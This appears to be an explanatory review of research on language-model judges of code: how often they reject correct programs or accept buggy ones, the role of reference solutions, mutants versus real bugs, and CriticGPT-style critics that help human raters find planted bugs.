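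Deciding whether two programs are equivalent is similar to what a judge does when it compares a candidate with a reference solution, though it is not quite the same as deciding whether one program is correct. If the judge calls two correct programs different, it may then reject one of them. The ranges below cover the combinations of languages, with 500 pairs for each.

| Model | Same language: equivalent pairs called different | Same language: non-equivalent pairs called equivalent | Two languages: equivalent pairs called different | Two languages: non-equivalent pairs called equivalent |
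|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 16–20% | 7–17% | 15–19% | 7–13% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 34–41% | 6–9% | 36–38% | 8–14% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 40–50% | 29–35% | 38–47% | 37–45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 93–96% | 0–1% | 97–98% |

o4-mini, the most accurate model, performed almost the same whether or not the programs were in the same language. Changing the language changes nearly everything about how a program looks, so this is further evidence that unfamiliar-looking code is not the main problem.

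Llama 3.1 8B called nearly every pair equivalent, but it rejected 88% of the correct Python programs in the experiment by Moon and colleagues. Whether it tends to accept or reject code evidently depends on the question, so neither result shows a general bias against unusual code.

Sun and colleagues also ran the models on an older benchmark, EquiBench, which allows a rough comparison between surface form and the other two kinds of unusualness. o4-mini's accuracy was 91% on Python pairs that differ through renamed variables and 82% on pairs of independently written programs. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 89% to 74%. Average program length was similar in the two sets. But these figures combine equivalent and non-equivalent pairs, so they do not show how much of the drop came from false rejections.

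Sun and colleagues found that o4-mini was more likely to call two programs equivalent if their code was more alike, even after controlling for difficulty, length, language and the true answer. The effect was small compared with that of the true answer. Favouring similar code can lead a judge to reject a correct program that looks unlike the reference, or to accept a buggy one that closely resembles it.

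Problem difficulty had a larger effect. From the easiest problems to the hardest, the share of equivalent pairs that o4-mini recognised fell from 83% to 54%, while the share of non-equivalent pairs that it accepted rose from 6% to 33%. The model became worse at telling the two kinds of pair apart, not just stricter, since a stricter model would have accepted fewer non-equivalent pairs. Most of the shifts that Moon and colleagues produced with comments and names were not of this kind.

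### Why models called equivalent programs different

To find the causes of these errors, Sun and colleagues ran o4-mini three times on each of 900 pairs. Its answers varied between runs for 162 pairs. For 81 pairs, its answer differed from the label in at least two runs. It marked equivalent pairs as different in 35 of these cases and non-equivalent pairs as equivalent in the other 46. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning eliminated nine of the 81 errors. The researchers read the remaining 72 by hand and grouped them into categories that combine both kinds of error.

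| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Overlooked a detail of the code, such as how a variable changes | 21 |
| Concluded from a general resemblance without comparing behaviour | 11 |
| Misunderstood a language feature or built-in function | 11 |
| Compared behaviour but misinterpreted the property that mattered | 6 |
| Lacked mathematical or algorithmic knowledge | 5 |
| Misunderstood what "equivalent" meant | 1 |
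| Was right, or had a defensible answer | 17 |

In one case, an unusual structure misled a model. Two programs counted pairs by moving pointers through a list, but one program moved them left and the other moved them right. The model treated this difference as evidence that the programs behaved differently. Its analysis was wrong about the ordering that made both directions work.

The last row of the table matters most for false rejections. In four of the 17 cases, the model had found something the contest's tests missed, either an input on which the two programs gave different outputs or a real risk of a crash. In the other 13, the problem allowed more than one valid answer, so the two programs could both be correct without being equivalent, and the label was wrong. For example, if a task asks for any route between two points, two correct programs can print different routes.

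In all 17 cases, the model called a pair different when it was labelled equivalent, so these cases make up almost half of its 35 apparent errors of that kind. Because Sun and colleagues looked only at cases where the model repeatedly disagreed with the label, this share does not apply to the whole dataset. The 17 cases do suggest that the false-rejection rates in the earlier table are somewhat too high.

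The 13 cases with several valid answers also show how a reference solution can mislead a judge. The judge may correctly observe that a candidate's output differs from the reference and then wrongly conclude that the candidate is incorrect. The judge has to use the specification to decide which differences matter.

Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, also judged the 81 pairs. Both agreed with the label on 19 of them, and neither did on 24. The pairs were all ones that o4-mini had failed, so these figures can't be used to rank the three models. Some of the 24 pairs that all three failed may be mislabelled too.

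### What developers prefer

A developer may prefer one of two correct programs because it is easier to read or fits better with the rest of a file. A judge that chooses the other program has not misjudged correctness. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* measures this kind of disagreement using developers' choices between two models' outputs. It uses about 500 choices in each of three settings: completing code in an editor, editing code on instruction, and asking for code in a chat.

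The best of the 13 judges agreed with the developers 68% of the time on completions, 56% on edits and 67% in chat, counting only decisions that stayed the same when the two candidates were swapped. On 30 examples per setting, the majority of a group of human annotators matched the developer's choice 83% of the time on completions, 67% on edits and 70% in chat.

To see where the judges' preferences differed from the developers', the researchers had GPT-5.1 rate which program in each pair better met a list of criteria, then estimated how much each criterion counted in each group's choices. For completions, the judges gave more weight than the developers to whether the code's function and logic matched the task, and less to whether it was explicit and clear. They also gave less weight to clarity in edits. In chat, they gave more weight to explanations and less to domain-specific detail and technical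 creativity.

One task was to compute, for each day, how many consecutive earlier days had a share price no higher than that day's. One completion was compact and handled every day in the same loop. The other set the first day's result explicitly and started the loop on the second day. The developer chose the explicit version, while five of the eight judges that answered consistently chose the compact one. Neither choice implies that the other program was wrong.

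This research gives reason to expect that judges will undervalue some code that developers like. It cannot show that they falsely reject such code, because the judges were prompted to choose the better response, considering relevance, accuracy and style, and not to check whether either program met a specification.

### Unusual algorithms

None of these four studies changes the algorithm while keeping the style and structure as similar as possible, so they provide only indirect evidence that judges penalise rare or clever algorithms. The judges in the chat setting gave technical creativity less weight than developers did, but that is a matter of preference. The programs that Sun and colleagues used often differed in their algorithms, but also in everything else.

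Zhao and colleagues describe one case in which the algorithm itself seems to have made the code hard to judge. The task was to change every number in a list to the same palindrome, a number that reads the same in both directions, while keeping the total difference between the original numbers and the palindrome as small as possible. The correct program sorted the palindromes by their distance from the list's median and tried only the closest 1,000. The wrong one tried every palindrome and was too slow.

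Qwen3 chose the slow program on the grounds that the best palindrome might lie outside the first 1,000. This was wrong, because the total cost never falls as the chosen number moves away from the median, so a palindrome nearest to the median on one side or the other is always among the best. Qwen3 had noticed the correct program's shortcut but had not worked out why it was safe. When a note described the correct program as the one with step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3 chose it. This is a single example from a small model, so it is little evidence of how often such errors occur.

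A direct test would use problems that have both a common and a rare solution. For the majority problem, the common solution might count every value in a dictionary, and the rare one might be Boyer and Moore's algorithm. Researchers could measure rarity by counting how often each algorithm appears in a large archive of contest submissions. They would write both solutions in the same language and style, with similar lengths and no comments, and confirm that both are correct. They would then introduce a comparable fault into a copy of each and have a judge assess all four programs separately.

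The number of problems does not have to be very large. If a judge accepted 85% of the common solutions and 70% of the rare ones, about 120 programs of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

The main difficulty is that rare algorithms are often harder to understand, so a judge might reject them for that reason rather than because they are rare. The set should therefore include problems whose rare solution is the simpler one. Researchers could also add a short, accurate comment explaining why each algorithm works. They would then have to add an equally confident comment to the mutants, because comments alone can make a judge more lenient.

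The mutants would also help to explain any difference in acceptance. If the judge rejected more of the correct rare programs and also caught more of the buggy rare ones, it would be applying a stricter standard to unfamiliar code. If it rejected more of the correct ones but missed more of the bugs, it would more likely be failing to follow the algorithm.

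## Why would a judge reject a correct solution that it could not have written?

A judge without a reference solution has to work out what a correct answer looks like. It can do this by solving the problem itself and rejecting any candidate that differs from its own answer. If its own answer is wrong, it will reject a correct candidate. This is the best-supported explanation for false rejections on hard problems, although most of the evidence comes from questions with a single right answer and very little comes from code.

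### Judging by solving

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues used 15 models both to write solutions and to judge them. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 on college-level knowledge and 901 on reasoning in ordinary language. None involved code, so applying the results to code is an inference.

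Each model attempted every problem 64 times. The difficulty score of a problem x is the average success rate of the models:

d(x) = (p₁(x) + p₂(x) + … + p₁₅(x)) / 15

Here p₁(x) is the share of the first model's attempts that were correct, and likewise for the other models. A low score means the problem is hard. The judges then assessed up to four correct and four wrong attempts by each author on each problem, and the numbers were adjusted where an author had too few of one kind. The judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict and never saw the right answer.

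Recognition rates fell steadily in all three fields as problems got harder, but detection rates showed no consistent trend. Recognition also declined this way in further tests of a 235-billion-parameter model and two models that reason at length. The decline occurred even when the prompt told the judge to solve the problem first and refer to its own solution.

For example, GPT-4o, as the judge, rejected a correct solution to one of the hardest problems, on which only 7.5% of all attempts succeeded. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to Alice's. The problem asks for the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, and either of the two that share a colour will make the bags match, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model,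 got this right. GPT-4o's evaluation correctly counted six balls and two favourable choices, but then stated that Bob had to return one specific ball and gave 1/5 as the correct answer. If Bob did have to return one specific ball, the probability would be 1/6.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini read GPT-4o's reasoning to see how common this was. On hard problems, it found a mistake in the judge's own solution in 39.1% of the false rejections. The researchers counted partial or implied solutions, and claims about what correct reasoning would be, as the judge's own solution, so this figure may include some mistakes in checking the candidate's steps. The other 61% must have had other causes or errors that GPT-4.1 mini overlooked.

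### What pure answer-matching would predict

Suppose a judge solves each problem itself and accepts a candidate only if their final answers match. Suppose also that the judge solves 90% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones, whether or not the candidate is right, and that when both are wrong, their answers match 10% of the time. The judge then accepts 90% of correct answers on easy problems and 30% on hard ones. The share of wrong answers it rejects falls much less, from 99% to 93%, because it accepts a wrong answer only when it has reached the same one. This resembles the pattern that Zhou and colleagues found.

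Matching also explains why judges did worse than chance on the hardest language problems, some of which had three possible answers. On those problems, a judge that always picks a wrong answer rejects every correct candidate. It also accepts half of the wrong candidates, because there are only two wrong answers, so its balanced accuracy is 25%. A judge that was merely too strict would score at least 50%. Balanced accuracy did not fall below chance in mathematics, where two wrong answers seldom coincide.

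Real judges don't rely on matching alone. They accepted many wrong answers from strong author models, which strict matching would rarely allow unless the judge and the author made the same mistakes.

Some of the false rejections may also have been fair. Zhou and colleagues counted an attempt as correct if its final answer was right, but judges were instructed to identify any mistakes. On a hard multiple-choice question, a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning or luck, and a judge that objects to the reasoning is following the prompt. This explanation applies less to mathematics, where lucky guesses are rarer, yet judges there also recognized correct solutions less often as problems got harder.

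### How it could happen with code

A judge reviewing the majority function from the first section, with a specification that guarantees a majority, might look for a table that counts every value. On [3,1,3,2,3], that table would hold three 3s, one 1 and one 2, so the answer is 3. The function also returns 3, but its counter drops to zero twice and ends at 1. If the judge treats `count` as a tally, it may report a logic error because the code seems to have lost two of the 3s.

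The judge's table is a good solution here, but it lacks the *invariant*, a statement that stays true after every pass through the loop. The invariant here is the pairing from the first section, with `count` giving the number of unpaired copies of the candidate. At the end of the example, the pairs are 3 with 1 and 3 with 2, and one 3 is left over, so the final `count` of 1 is correct.

The judge could also reject the function because the judge's reference solution is wrong. Suppose that solution, which uses a table, has an off-by-one error and requires at least four occurrences in a list of five. On [2,2,1,1,2], where 2 occurs three times, it finds no majority. The function correctly returns 2, and the judge rejects it.

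The judge can also trace the code incorrectly. On [1,2,2], it may correctly identify the answer as 2 but omit the step where the function replaces its candidate when the counter reaches zero, and so predict that the function returns 1.

These mistakes need different remedies. A correct reference would fix the off-by-one error, and running the code would expose the failed trace. Neither would explain the invariant, although a judge that saw the right output on many inputs might be less likely to reject the code.

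The evidence on code does not show which of these mistakes is most common. Nearly half of the complaints Jin and Chen collected cited unspecific logic errors, and any of these mistakes could lead to such a complaint. When Sun and colleagues read o4-mini's mistakes about pairs of programs, they found more cases of overlooked detail than of missing algorithmic knowledge, which suggests that failed traces are common.

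A wrong reference solution is unlikely to explain most false rejections on easy tasks. GPT-4o can solve most HumanEval tasks, but with Jin and Chen's shortest prompt it rejected about a quarter of the correct programs, even though it had no written solution to compare them with.

### Is checking not easier than solving?

Checking a solution is sometimes easier than finding one, so a judge does not always have to solve the problem itself. Zhou and colleagues mention convex optimisation, where a short calculation called a dual certificate can prove that a solution is the best possible. Suppose the task is to make x + y as small as possible while keeping x + 2y ≥ 4 and 2x + y ≥ 5. Someone proposes x = 2 and y = 1, which gives x + y = 3. Adding the two conditions gives 3x + 3y ≥ 9, so x + y can never be less than 3, and the proposal is optimal.

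In one of their experiments, which used fairly easy mathematics problems, GPT-4o also wrote less when judging an answer (193 tokens on average, a token being a word or part of a word) than when solving the problem itself (about 480). When it filtered answers from the much smaller Qwen3-4B, 95.4% of the answers it kept were correct, compared with 95.2% of the answers GPT-4o wrote itself. But 93.8% of Qwen3-4B's answers were correct before filtering, so there were few wrong ones to remove.

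With code, this advantage mostly applies to showing that a program is wrong, because one failing input is enough. For the majority function, that input was [1,2,3], since the specification did not guarantee a majority. A judge that has found a real bug should usually be able to give such an input, and asking for one would expose many false rejections.

A single test can't show that a program is correct, because a correct program must work on every allowed input. Even with only three possible values, there are 59,049 lists of ten elements, and a passing test covers one of them. A proof covers every input, and checking a proof can be fairly easy. For the majority function, a judge would confirm that the invariant holds before the loop starts, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the right answer at the end. But a judge that receives only the specification and the program has to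 find the invariant first, which is much of the work of solving the problem.

*Coding Triangle* (2025) supports this distinction between one input and all inputs. Models judged individual test cases for programming problems, each an input with its expected output. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, judged up to 90% of the official test cases correctly, with similar accuracy on easy and hard problems. The researchers left out long test cases, so a model may have been able to work out a single output even when it could not write a general solution. When models judged test cases they had written, most of their mistakes were accepting wrong cases. A model that misunderstands a problem can evidently repeat the mistake when it checks its own work.

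### Does a correct reference help?

The difficulty scores in *Variation in Verification* are averages over all the models, so they do not show whether the judge itself could solve a given problem. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *No Free Labels*. They used 160 new business and finance questions, plus questions from MT-Bench, an older conversational benchmark whose incorrect reference answers they had fixed by hand. Human annotators marked 1,200 model answers as correct or incorrect. Five judges then marked answers when given no reference, a reference they had written themselves, or one written by a person.

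The next table splits the results by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself. The figures are Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the annotators on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The judges both marked single answers and chose between two answers, and the table shows the format in which agreement was generally higher.

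| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | incorrect | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
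| Qwen 2.5 7B | incorrect | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | correct | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | incorrect | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed with the annotators much less on questions it had answered incorrectly than on those it had answered correctly. A human reference closed most of that gap and, on average, reduced both false rejections and false acceptances.

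Writing its own reference helped a judge on questions it could answer. On questions it could not answer, agreement fell for four judges and stayed the same for Phi 4, but the margins of error were wide, and in the other format agreement rose for two of the five. These results show that writing a reference does not reliably help on questions the judge gets wrong, but they do not show that it does harm. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) cites earlier work in which judges improved when they first wrote their own correct answer. Both findings can hold, because the average over all questions can rise even if the hardest ones do not benefit.

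The quality of the reference mattered more than who wrote it. GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed as correct worked nearly as well as human-written ones. When Krumdick and colleagues supplied a subtly wrong reference, judges rejected many correct answers, but an unrelated reference did not have this effect. The prompt stated that the reference was always correct, so judges had reason to trust it, though GPT-4o sometimes overruled it. In one case, GPT-4o pointed out that the reference had swapped the definitions of two retirement products and accepted the correct answer.

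The improvement with human references comes partly from how the annotators graded. Their guidelines required them to grade only against the reference and to treat it as correct even if they noticed a mistake in it, so a judge with the same reference would agree with them more often.

A correct reference solution helps less when the judge can mark accurately without one, but a false reference can still mislead newer models. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, marked answers to 1,151 school and university-textbook questions. Their marking errors were small with a correct solution or with none, but a false solution more than doubled every model's average error.

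On harder questions, a judge's accuracy can depend on whether it has the answer key. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), Claude Opus marked 4,530 answers to calculation questions about solar cells. With the key, it agreed with the computed result 99.4% of the time and rejected only 2.3% of correct answers, but agreement fell sharply without the key.

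There is less evidence for code. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro judge written plans for solving competitive-programming problems, with a correct plan as the reference. The model agreed strongly with an expert on whether a plan was correct. But the paper didn't test the model without the reference, so the results don't show how much the reference helped. The model also judged plans rather than programs.

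### Does a reference count against different solutions?

A numeric answer is easy to compare with a reference, but a program's resemblance to a reference is a poor guide to whether it is correct. Two correct programs may share few lines, and Zhao and colleagues point out that a tiny edit can make a correct program wrong. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering*, older automatic metrics that compare text often penalise correct code translations that are written differently from the reference.

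A language model can compare what two programs do instead of how they look, but this is hard too. *EquiBench* (2025), the benchmark of program pairs that Sun and colleagues also used, treats this comparison as reasoning about all possible inputs. A judge with a reference program therefore still has to consider every input.

A judge may also mistake the details of the reference for requirements. *Rubricon* (2026), a paper on a system that writes marking criteria, describes an attempt to have a model compare each answer with an expert's and turn the flaws it found into new criteria. These criteria tended to make the expert's particular choices obligatory, which risked penalising other valid answers. With code, a judge might demand a counting table because the reference has one. Similarly, the human annotators in *No Free Labels* had to mark an answer as incorrect if its intermediate steps disagreed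 with the reference, even if its conclusion was the same. That study therefore cannot show whether references made judges unfair to unusual solutions.

Mathematical proofs resemble code more than numerical answers do, because a theorem can have several quite different proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that struggling to solve a problem made a model worse at marking partial progress on it without a reference. In 16 of the 20 cases with the largest disagreements in marks, the proof was polished but had fundamental logical errors. This suggests that a reference can prevent missed errors as well as false rejections.

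*RefGrader* (2025) uses several reference solutions because a problem can be solved in more than one way. A model groups the reference proofs by similarity, finds the group closest to the candidate and marks the candidate against that group. Even the simplest version did better than a grader that marked in a single step. For the majority problem, the references might include a counting table, a sorted list and Boyer and Moore's algorithm. The approach only works if somebody has already written a reference that uses the unusual method.

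A reference can also supply correct results without prescribing a method. *Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks* (2026) compared three evaluators: one with no reference, one with written instructions for computing the answer, and one with a program that computed it from current data. The evaluator with the program agreed most closely with people and used the fewest tokens. A trusted program could similarly give a code judge the correct output for any input it chose, so the judge would not need to compare the candidate's algorithm with the reference's. The judge would still have to find inputs on which a buggy candidate fails.

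## Why do subtle bugs get past a judge?

A buggy program can look right and return the right output. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, a study from OpenAI, give the example of a Python function that makes a list of n empty lists:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]
```

The planted bug changes the last line to `return [[]] * n`. For n = 3, both versions return [[], [], []]. But the buggy result contains the same list three times, so a caller who appends 1 to the first list gets [[1], [1], [1]] instead of [[1], [], []]. To catch this, a judge has to account for how Python repeats a list and what happens after the function returns.

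In this example, the judge has all the information it needs to find the bug. With code from a larger project, some of that information may be missing.

### How often GPT-4-turbo accepted wrong functions

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* tested eight models as both authors and judges. Six were open models from the DeepSeek Coder and CodeLlama families, with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters, and the other two were GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. All eight are now old, so the results describe an earlier generation of judges.

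The problems came from CoderEval, a benchmark of Java and Python functions, many of which depend on other code. The researchers first checked the benchmark's tests and dropped 86 of the 460 problems, 59 because the official solution failed the tests and 27 because a function that did nothing useful passed them. That left 374 human-written functions, and the eight models wrote another 2,312. Every model then judged all 2,686 functions from the description, the signature and the code, without a reference solution.

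GPT-4-turbo was the best judge overall. The table compares it with the smallest model.

| Judge and language | Correct code rejected | Buggy code accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, Java | 28% | 50% | 61% |
| GPT-4-turbo, Python | 54% | 35% | 56% |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, Java | 18% | 79% | 52% |

DeepSeek Coder accepted about four in five Java functions whether or not they worked. GPT-4-turbo did somewhat better, but it still accepted about half of the incorrect Java functions. It was stricter in Python, where it missed fewer bugs but rejected more than half of the correct functions.

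These figures come from a prompt that had the judge reason step by step before answering. The other three prompts gave similar results. GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the tests, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.15 to 0.21 in Java and from 0.05 to 0.11 in Python.

The same model was much better at grading written summaries of functions. Its agreement with people on whether a summary covered the function's content was about 0.6 on a similar scale. The model could apparently understand what a function was for without being able to tell whether the code worked.

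### What the judges overlooked

The researchers read 15 false acceptances and 15 false rejections from each judge. Three causes accounted for nearly all the false acceptances.

| Cause | Share of false acceptances | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Uncaught wrong behaviour | 37% | The judge overlooked a bug, such as a missing check for null values that the description asked for |
| Missing context | 32% | The judge did not know that the function had to use particular objects or other code elements |
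| Ambiguous requirements | 27% | The description did not settle what the function should do |

Suppose a project stores dates in its own `Day` class, but a function that should return a date returns an ordinary string. The function may match its description and still fail every test. A judge without information about the `Day` class cannot detect this bug, however good its reasoning. The researchers found that 59% of the false acceptances involved either this kind of missing information or an unclear description.

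That share may not apply to good judges. The sample gave every model equal weight, so only 15 of the 120 false acceptances came from GPT-4-turbo, and most came from models that could hardly judge code. The researchers also repeated their analysis on the 138 problems whose functions needed nothing beyond the standard library, and the judges did no better. Missing context explains some mistakes, but not the poor results overall.

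The false rejections had different causes. In a third of them, the judge criticised statements that were not in the function, or said it lacked something it had. In another 19%, the judge misunderstood a statement. In other cases, the judge objected to speed or another quality unrelated to correctness, and in a few, the judge was right and the tests had missed a bug.

### Low marks for human-written code

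The judges were harsher on functions that people had written. The researchers measured this with a bias coefficient:

bias = share of functions the judge accepts − share that pass their tests

All the human-written functions passed, so GPT-4-turbo's coefficient of −0.47 in Java means it rejected 47% of them. Its coefficients for the models' functions were all positive, from 0.19 to 0.41.

The difference in sign proves little. A judge cannot accept too many functions from a set in which every function is correct, but it can from the models' Java functions, about two-thirds of which were wrong. A fairer comparison uses only correct functions. The coefficients and the rates in the first table together imply that GPT-4-turbo rejected roughly a fifth of the correct Java functions that models had written, so a large gap remains.

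The researchers suggest that human-written code looks less natural to a language model, but the difficulty of the problems could also explain the gap. Every problem, including the hardest, had a human-written function, while only problems that some model had solved had a correct model-written one. Judges in *Variation in Verification*, the experiment with 15 models described in the previous section, also recognised fewer correct answers on hard problems. Comparing human and model solutions to the same problems would help separate the two explanations.

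### Planted bugs and harmless rewrites

GPT-4-turbo might have accepted a correct function by understanding the code or by luck. To find out which, the researchers took 332 correct functions that both GPT models had accepted and made two altered copies of each. One was a mutant, chosen at random from those an automatic tool had generated. The other was rewritten without changing its behavior, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, swapping the two branches of a condition or renaming a variable.

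A judge that understood the original should reject the mutant and accept the rewrite. Both models rejected at least 88% of the mutants in each language, and GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% of the Python ones. But GPT-4-turbo accepted only 79% of the Java rewrites and 64% of the Python ones, and GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 54% in Java and 46% in Python.

The rewrites probably did not cause all of these rejections. The researchers chose functions that the judges had already accepted, and some of those acceptances must have been lucky. GPT-4-turbo did not judge the unchanged functions again, so nobody knows how many it would have rejected a second time. It still treated mutants and rewrites very differently, which is evidence of some understanding.

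GPT-4-turbo accepted half of the wrong Java functions that models had written, but at most 12% of the Java mutants. One reason for the gap is that the mutants came from functions it had already judged correctly, which were probably among the easier ones. The mutation tool also edits code by matching patterns in the text, so it can leave a line that doesn't fit the surrounding code. A model that misreads a description, by contrast, may write a function that is wrong throughout but internally consistent. Finally, a mutant's fault is in the code itself, so a judge can detect it without information about the project.

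Mahmud's judges also missed more real bugs than planted ones, so a detection rate measured on mutants is likely to flatter a judge.

### Scoring the code by its probability

Mutants can be hard for a judge too. *Semantic vs. Structural Signals* (Fedrushkov, He and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of assessing code without running it, using HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval in several programming languages. In the first, a model gave each solution a quality score. The second measured the probability the model assigned to the code, given the task.

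A model can assign a probability even to a program that somebody else wrote. For a program with tokens t₁ to tₙ, the calculation is:

log P(code | task) = log P(t₁ | task) + log P(t₂ | task, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | task, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each term is negative, and an unexpected token makes the total much lower. This total differs from the YES/NO score in the first section, which uses the probability of a verdict on the code.

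The explicit judges, especially the larger models, did well on model-generated code but failed to distinguish correct solutions from minimal mutants. Log-probability did worse on generated code, but it was consistently higher for the benchmark's own solution than for its mutant.

In the majority function from the first section, the counter starts at 0, and a mutant starts it at 1. Suppose a model gives the 0 a probability of 0.9 and the 1 a probability of 0.03, and the probabilities of all other tokens stay the same. The mutant's total log-probability is then lower by ln(0.9/0.03), or about 3.4. The programs are otherwise identical, so even a small penalty puts the correct one ahead.

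A second correct program might be 20 tokens longer than the mutant, with each extra token having a probability of 0.8. Those tokens lower its total log-probability by 20 × 0.22, or about 4.5, so the mutant scores better. Dividing by length would reduce this problem, but unusual names or an unusual algorithm would still count against a correct program. Bugs in model-written code are also hard to catch this way, because the model produced them by choosing tokens to which it assigned high probability.

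Log-probability can also miss a bug caused by missing code. If the majority function lacks a second pass that the specification requires, every line is still familiar. Fedrushkov and colleagues conclude that log-probability captures whether the code is locally consistent, while explicit judges capture whether the solution fits the task. A minimal mutant mostly fits the task, which may be why explicit judges give it a good mark.

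The models may also have memorised some of HumanEval's published solutions and so given them higher probability. Rewriting each solution without changing its behaviour would have tested this. If the rewrite lost as much probability as the mutant, the method would be detecting departures from familiar text, whether or not they were bugs.

It is not clear why these judges had so much trouble with mutants, even though GPT-4-turbo rejected nearly all of the ones made from CoderEval functions. GPT-4o also caught nearly all of the buggy HumanEval programs in Jin and Chen's experiment. The experiments used different models, mutations and answer formats. A judge that scores on a coarse scale may give the correct program and the mutant the same score, even if it would have rejected the mutant in a yes/no test.

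### Why a stronger author's mistakes are harder to find

A judge's detection rate also depends on which model wrote the wrong answer. When Zhou and colleagues tested judges on mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. To make the comparison fair, they measured detection only on problems that all the answering models had got wrong at least once.

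Detection fell in this way for nearly all the judges, on knowledge and reasoning questions as well as mathematics. It also fell when the judges were reasoning models or a model with 235 billion parameters, and when the researchers changed the prompt. Judges also accepted more of the correct answers from strong authors, so recognition rates rose slightly.

Weak authors often contradict themselves or make other surface errors, so a judge can reject their answers without solving the problem. When a strong author misses a case early on, it tends to carry the mistake through consistently, which produces a well-organised wrong answer that is harder to catch. Zhou and colleagues had another model look for surface errors in the answers, and it found fewer as the authors got stronger.

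The drop from 68% to 17% may be partly due to the choice of models. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same family, so they may share some misconceptions, and the paper cites other work in which judges did particularly well on answers from a different family. Faulty labels could also contribute, because they make up a larger share of a strong author's apparent errors. If the automatic marking wrongly fails 1% of correct answers, about 1 in 100 answers marked wrong will actually be correct for an author that is right half the time, compared with about 16 in 100 for an author that is right 95% of the time. A good judge would accept those answers and appear to miss errors, but this effect is too small to explain the whole drop.

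Filtering helps weak authors more because their mistakes are easy to spot. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. GPT-4o was a better filter than Qwen2.5-7B, but its advantage shrank as the authors improved because both judges caught fewer mistakes.

None of these problems involved programming, but a similar effect could occur in code. A weak author might use an undefined variable, while a strong one might misread "at least" as "more than" and apply that reading consistently in the code, comments and examples. A judge would have to go back to the specification to notice the second error.

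The same pattern may appear in the CoderEval results. GPT-4-turbo's bias coefficient in Java was 0.19 for functions by DeepSeek Coder 1.3B and 0.41 for its own. GPT-4-turbo writes fewer wrong functions, so if it had caught the same share of both models' bugs, the coefficient for its own functions should have been lower. It therefore probably missed a larger share of its own bugs. Those bugs may have been subtler, or GPT-4-turbo may have favoured its own code, though the researchers found only a very small preference of that kind.

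An experiment in an appendix by McAleese and colleagues gives more direct evidence on code. They gave ChatGPT many attempts at hard contest problems and collected pairs of solutions in which one passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors then had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running either, sometimes with the help of a model's critique. The critiques made no significant difference, because the model could not find the bugs. The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage because ChatGPT had many attempts at each solution, while the critic had one attempt at each review. They did not test whether a critic with more computing time would do better. A later section covers more recent evidence from Anthropic's benchmark of logic bugs.

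### Finding more bugs and inventing more bugs

The main purpose of the OpenAI study was to help people check code. Companies train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers, and a rater who overlooks a bug rewards the model for writing it. McAleese and colleagues therefore trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write reviews that quote parts of a program and describe what is wrong with them.

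Most of CriticGPT's training data contained planted bugs. Contractors added a subtle error to code that ChatGPT had written, then described the error as if they had found it in a review. They were also asked to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several reviews of the altered program. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT learned to write reviews that the reward model scored highly.

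The researchers compared the critics with human reviewers from among the contractors who helped train ChatGPT. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Although they could run the code and the critics could not, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs. The human reviews were shorter, and the reviewers sometimes did not know the library a program used. The researchers accept that some people could beat the models.

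Contractors also preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones in 63% of comparisons on code with natural bugs, meaning errors that ChatGPT had made and a person already noticed. These bugs were easier to find than the planted ones and usually less serious.

A critic can evidently improve at finding the kinds of bugs it trains on while getting worse at finding others. CriticGPT was trained on planted bugs and learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among them. As a result, before the researchers added a search step, its reviews of natural bugs could be less complete than ChatGPT's.

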